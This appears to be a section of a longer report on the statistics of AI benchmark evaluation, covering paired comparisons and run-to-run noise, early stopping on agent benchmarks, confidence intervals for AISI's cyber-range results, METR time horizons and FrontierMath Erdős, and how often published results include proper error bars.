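For scores near 80% or 20%, every figure is a fifth smaller.

Wang explains the rule with a model in which both systems have the same success probability on each question. These probabilities are drawn from a $\text{Beta}(\bar p, 1-\bar p)$ distribution, so many are close to 0 or 1. Half of each system's variance is within questions, so the ICC is 0.5. The two systems' within-question variances add up to $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, and there is no data noise because their success probabilities are equal on every question.

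The rule can also hold when the systems are less alike. For two systems with the same score and the same ICC, the single-run variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A - B) = 2\bar p(1-\bar p)(1 - \rho r),$$

where $r$ is the correlation between their success probabilities. Wang's rule is correct whenever $\rho r$ is about 0.5. In the running example, it gives a standard error of 7.1 points on 50 tasks. The correct figure is 6.1 points if the agents have a correlation of 0.9 and 8.1 if they have a correlation of 0.5.

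Wang lists some exceptions to the trend. When models do little better than guess on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, every question has about the same success probability. Comparing two models on the same questions then cancels little shared variation in difficulty, and the variance of the difference is close to $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. Two SWE-bench entries from one team also departed from the trend, because a deterministic filter replaced a fresh answer from the model.

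These exceptions are one reason a single error bar per model can't suit every comparison on a leaderboard. The same gap may be statistically significant between two near-identical systems but not between either of them and a very different one.

### How noisy comparisons fit with high ICCs

Wang's finding that run-to-run noise dominates may seem to conflict with the ICCs of 0.5 to 0.8 in the previous section. But those describe single scores, and for similar systems much of the between-task variance cancels in a paired difference. By the earlier formula for $\rho_D$, run-to-run noise is the larger part of a paired comparison when

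$$r > 2 - \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

If Wang's rule of thumb also holds, then $\rho r = 0.5$ and the formula for $\rho_D$ reduces to $2\rho - 1$.

| ICC of each system | Correlation above which run-to-run noise dominates | $\rho_D$ under the rule of thumb | Reduction in standard error from unlimited epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.4 | 37% |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 23% |
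| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.8 | 11% |

Zhou and colleagues measured a median ICC of 0.74, which is close to the point where the two parts are equal. Wang's MATH500 result, with $\rho_D$ below 0.2, is consistent with ICCs below about 0.6. Bay and Yearick measured an ICC of 0.40 for a small model on the same benchmark.

Wang's result is therefore most likely to fail for systems that behave almost deterministically, as in the low-temperature runs on CRUXEval. Some Llama models also had unusually high data noise because their answers hardly varied, which Wang attributes to faulty settings. GPT-6 Astra's ICCs of 0.83 and 0.93 on desktop tasks would give a $\rho_D$ of 0.66 or more under the rule of thumb.

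It may also fail for systems with different strengths. Wang suggests that language models resemble each other because companies train them on similar data with similar methods. Two agents with different tools may have less in common, as the $\rho_D$ of about 0.71 in the laboratory-ranking tasks suggests. Wang's analysis treats all questions as independent, and allowing for families of related tasks would probably increase the data noise.

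### When averaging measures the wrong thing

Averaging measures only how often a single run succeeds, and a majority vote can erase the gap between two models. Averaging can also favour the wrong model. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 10% chance of solving each question, while model B always solves half of them and never the rest. Averaging over many epochs would clearly show B ahead by 50% to 10%, even though A could solve every question given enough attempts.

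A is the better choice if the user can check answers reliably, as with formal proofs, because it would solve 99% of the questions within 44 attempts each, while B would still solve only half. Wang notes that the later stages of training can produce this trade-off, raising the average while making a model's answers less diverse.

Wang still recommends averaging for controlled experiments, such as testing a change to a model's architecture, unless the change targets the benchmark or mainly affects how varied the answers are.

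### Whether harder tasks make up for small samples

Some evaluators defend very small agent benchmarks on the grounds that nobody can pass their tasks by guessing. Wang accepts this argument in an extreme case, since nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved a famous open problem. But such a success would be so informative because everyone expects the model to fail, which also means that a failure reveals almost nothing.

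A pass/fail task with a 50% chance of success provides one bit of information, while one with a 2% chance provides 0.14 bits on average. It therefore takes about seven tasks at 2% to provide as much information as one at 50%.

Once systems pass some of the hard tasks, they begin to differ in which ones they pass, and Wang argues that the usual statistical standards then apply. An 89-task benchmark on which two agents score 50% has the same standard error whether its tasks take ten minutes or ten hours. Wang suggests getting more information from each task. An interviewer who watches a candidate work through a hard problem learns far more than whether the final answer was right, whereas most benchmarks record only a pass or a fail after hours of work.

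Evaluators can also combine results from several benchmarks. For each benchmark, Wang divides the gap between the two systems by the gap's standard error to get a z-score. With equal weights, the combined z-score is the sum of the z-scores divided by the square root of the number of benchmarks. If B leads A by 1.2 standard errors on each of four independent benchmarks, no single lead is significant, but the combined z-score of $4.8/2 = 2.4$ is significant. This shows that B is better on average over those benchmarks, which may measure different abilities.

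### Stopping partway through a benchmark

Agent runs are expensive, so evaluators may want to stop as soon as a partial run shows which system is better. In July 2026, Huang studied how early they could stop by replaying completed public records from SWE-bench Lite and Verified, AppWorld (where agents operate apps by writing code) and tau-bench (where agents use tools while dealing with a user). For each pair of systems, Huang revealed the task results in at least 500 different orders and checked whether the partial record led to the same decision as the full one.

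The rule decides whether system A beats system B by more than a threshold $\delta$ on the full benchmark. At each stage, it resamples the tasks seen so far. It returns "yes" if A's lead exceeds $\delta$ and at most 5% of the resampled leads are at or below $\delta$. It returns "no" if A's lead is at or below $\delta$ and at most 5% of the resampled leads exceed it. Either answer also requires that the tasks seen so far include roughly the right number from each group, such as each code repository. Otherwise the comparison stays unresolved.

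Huang counts a share of the tasks as sufficient if at most 25% of comparisons stay unresolved and three kinds of error are each at most 5%: a wrong "yes", a wrong "no" and a decision made before the run has covered every group. Huang tested shares in steps of 5%.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs of systems | Share needed, $\delta$ = 0 | $\delta$ = 5 points | $\delta$ = 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
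| AppWorld | 585 | 153 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench | 278 | 6 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 496 | 78 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 276 | not reached by 95% | 55% | 35% |

A comparison is hard to resolve when the gap between two systems is close to the threshold, so the choice of threshold affects how many comparisons are hard. On SWE-bench Lite, 77 of the 276 pairs were within 5 points of each other. At a threshold of zero, these pairs are hard to resolve whether the evaluator asks if A beats B or if B beats A. At a threshold of 5 points, a system that trails by 2 is 7 points short, so a partial run can soon rule out a 5-point lead. Raising the threshold from zero to 5 points cuts the share of questions with a gap within 5 points of the threshold from 28% to 22%.

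A higher threshold doesn't always help. On tau-bench, the required share rose with the threshold, although four systems are too few to show a pattern.

On SWE-bench Lite, 27% of the comparisons were still unresolved after 285 of 300 tasks, even though the last 15 can rarely change the decision. This also reflects how the rule works. Resampling treats the 285 tasks as a sample from an infinite population, so the calculated uncertainty barely shrinks as the run nears its end. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error with 285 tasks is about 3 points, and leads of less than about 5 points stay unresolved. Gaps of 5 points or less made up 28% of the comparisons, close to the 27% left unresolved.

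On SWE-bench Verified, the requirement to cover every repository is probably the main obstacle to resolving comparisons. With a quarter of the tasks, about 94% of comparisons were unresolved, even though 54 of the 78 pairs differed by more than 10 points. A test on about 124 tasks would usually detect gaps that large. On SWE-bench Lite, loosening the requirement by one task per repository made 75% of the tasks sufficient at a threshold of zero.

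Covering the required mix of domains is still useful. When Huang ran the cheapest 25% of tau-bench tasks first, the cost fell to 11.5% of the full run's, but the tasks never covered that mix. At a threshold of 10 points, the partial run missed both real leads.

Huang's error rates don't apply to new tasks, because every replay shuffles the same completed record. A full replay always agrees with the full benchmark, even if A leads by a single task that it passed by luck. An evaluator needs the population standard error to judge whether A would lead on another 300 tasks, and on SWE-bench Lite that error is too large to resolve most gaps under 6 points.

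### Ten attempts at one cyberattack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and that no earlier model had completed it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

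Fisher's exact test, which compares pass rates from two separate sets of runs, gives a p-value of 0.37 for 6 passes out of 10 against 3 out of 10. The Wilson intervals are 31% to 83% and 11% to 60%. If the true rates were 60% and 30%, each version would need about 40 attempts for 80% power.

AISI had further evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview was stronger. The newer version completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version never did. If the earlier version also made ten attempts at it, a test that combines both scenarios gives a p-value of about 0.07. The newer version's improvement over an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, is clearer. The newer version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and Opus 4.6 in none of 10, which gives a p-value of 0.011. The earlier version completed it in 3 of 10, and comparing that with Opus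 4.6 gives a p-value of 0.21.

All these tests concern specific scenarios. For "The Last Ones" alone, $n$ is 1, so the results can't show how success varies from one network to another. Adding the second scenario hardly helps, because the newer version's rates of 60% and 30% average 45%, with a two-task t interval of ±191 points.

Counting steps, as Wang recommends, provides more information per attempt. The earlier Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. But the steps aren't 32 independent tasks, because an agent that gets stuck early never reaches the later ones. An evaluator should therefore treat each attempt's step count as one result.

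AISI also has a suite of narrower cyber tasks, which it uses to estimate the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Only six of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview passed all six every time. The Wilson interval for six out of six starts at 61%, so the result doesn't show that the model would pass 80% of other tasks that long. AISI says these models are at the limit of what the suite can measure.

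### METR's longest tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar quantity for software tasks. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the agent six times on each task, and fits a curve relating the agent's success probability to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR's 95% interval for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a more than sixfold range. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite, where only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

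METR calculates the interval with a three-level bootstrap, described in its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The bootstrap draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each drawn family, then attempts within each drawn task. METR refits the curve to each resample, giving each task less weight if it belongs to a large family. The resulting interval accounts for related tasks and run-to-run noise, as an interval for the task population should.

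The method also shows why the upper end is so high. Each family is missing from about 37% of resamples. If a system's failures on long tasks come mostly from one or two families, some resamples contain almost none of those failures. In those resamples, the fitted curve stays high even for the longest tasks, and its crossing point lies far beyond them. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes the related point that, of the 228 tasks, those near the length where a model succeeds half the time mostly determine the width of its interval.

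More attempts at the same tasks would add little precision. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. This implies an intra-class correlation of roughly 0.67 to 0.78, depending on how the success probabilities of the mixed tasks are spread. After six attempts per task, unlimited further attempts would narrow the interval for GPT-5's pass rate on these tasks by only 2% to 4%.

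Adding new tasks makes estimates more precise. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes expanding the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, which raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and significantly narrowed the intervals for recent models.

METR resamples tasks separately for each model, so whether two models' intervals overlap is a poor test of whether their horizons differ. A resample that leaves out the hardest long tasks raises the estimated horizon of both models, and much of that shared uncertainty would cancel in a paired comparison. METR publishes its raw data, so an evaluator could use the same resampled tasks for both models and calculate an interval for the ratio of their horizons.

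### Two solved problems out of 68

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five models on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300, and had to write a proof or disproof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

Two discordant tasks are far too few for a significant difference under the six-task rule. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.5 for Astra against any of the others. The Wilson interval is 0.8% to 10.1% for Astra's score and 0% to 5.3% for a score of zero.

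Those calculations treat the conjectures as a sample from a wider population that is hard to define. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems as the most interesting and difficult, and he says the selection is heavily biased towards his own favourite topics and Erdős's. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cautions that they aren't a sample from all fields of mathematics.

Some conclusions are about the fixed set of tasks itself. For example, a single verified proof is enough to show that a current AI system can solve open problems of real mathematical interest without human help, so no significance test is needed. Specific open problems are also among the cases where Wang allows the fixed-set reading.

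Whether Astra is better than the other models on these particular conjectures is a separate question, and single attempts give a noisy answer because results vary from run to run. A model with a 30% chance of solving each of the two conjectures Astra solved would fail both about half the time.

Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, though not under the benchmark's fixed conditions. Counting the benchmark run, Astra solved problem 74 in six of six attempts and problem 126 in four of four, always for less than $300. These two problems were singled out because of the first successes, so a fair test should use only the later attempts, five on problem 74 and three on problem 126. If Astra and a given rival were equally good on both problems, the chance that the only failure on each problem would be the rival's is $\frac{1}{6} \times \frac{1}{4}$, or about 4%. For all four rivals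 together, the chance is less than 1 in 4,000. The extra runs give fairly strong evidence of a real difference on these two problems, as long as the changes to the agent's setup didn't matter much.

Astra solved three other conjectures at least once across all its attempts, but each of those solutions cost more than $300. A rerun under the benchmark's own rules would therefore probably give a score close to 2 out of 68. The 3% score is much more precise as a score on the fixed set than the population interval suggests.

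The conjectures aren't fully independent either. Seven concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), and one insight might settle several of them. Three others give different answers to the same question, so proving one would disprove the other two and raise a model's score by 4.4 points.

The set is also shrinking. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by anyone as of 29 October 2026. Later models may have seen those solutions in training, so Epoch AI suggests comparing all models on the remaining problems. Removing all 17 would leave 51 problems, and Astra's two solutions would no longer count.

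Epoch AI expects failures to stay informative, because a later model that fails a problem an earlier model solved is presumably weaker. That inference is reasonable for problem 74, which Astra solved on every attempt. But a single failure on problem 1 would be very weak evidence that a later model is worse, because Astra itself solved that problem in only two of four attempts.

### How often results come with statistics

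Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test. When AI companies publish error bars, they usually plot one standard error on each side of the score and often don't label the bars. METR's time horizons were the only results Arawjo had seen with 95% confidence intervals.

An error bar of one standard error covers the true score only about 68% of the time, though many readers assume the true score is almost certainly inside it. Arawjo therefore advises doubling the width of such bars before comparing models. The wider bars are right for judging one score, but requiring that they not overlap can be too strict for comparing two. Arawjo points out that when 95% intervals from two separate samples just touch, the p-value is about 0.006.

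For two models that answered the same questions once each, Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the difference between their scores is about equal to the standard error of a single score. If error bars of one standard error just touch, the scores are two standard errors apart, which gives a p-value of about 0.05. An unpaired comparison would give 0.16. Readers can use this rule to interpret error bars only if they know what the bars represent.

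Some error bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Arawjo quotes an Anthropic label that describes "bootstrap sampling within problems", which, taken literally, measures only run-to-run noise. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's confidence intervals for the same omission. For an agent like A in the running example, five runs of 89 tasks would give an interval of ±2.5 points counting only run-to-run noise, and ±9.1 points if the choice of tasks is included. According to Wang, the Llama 3 report's intervals include the choice of questions but ignore pairing, so they are wider than a comparison of two models requires.

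Wang asks benchmark builders to publish question-level results, ideally with several answers per question, so that others can calculate whichever standard error they need. Overall scores from repeated runs give a much less precise estimate of run-to-run variance than individual answers do. In Wang's example of 100 questions, each answered five times with a 50% chance of success, the estimate from the five overall scores is about 500 times as variable as the one from the individual answers.
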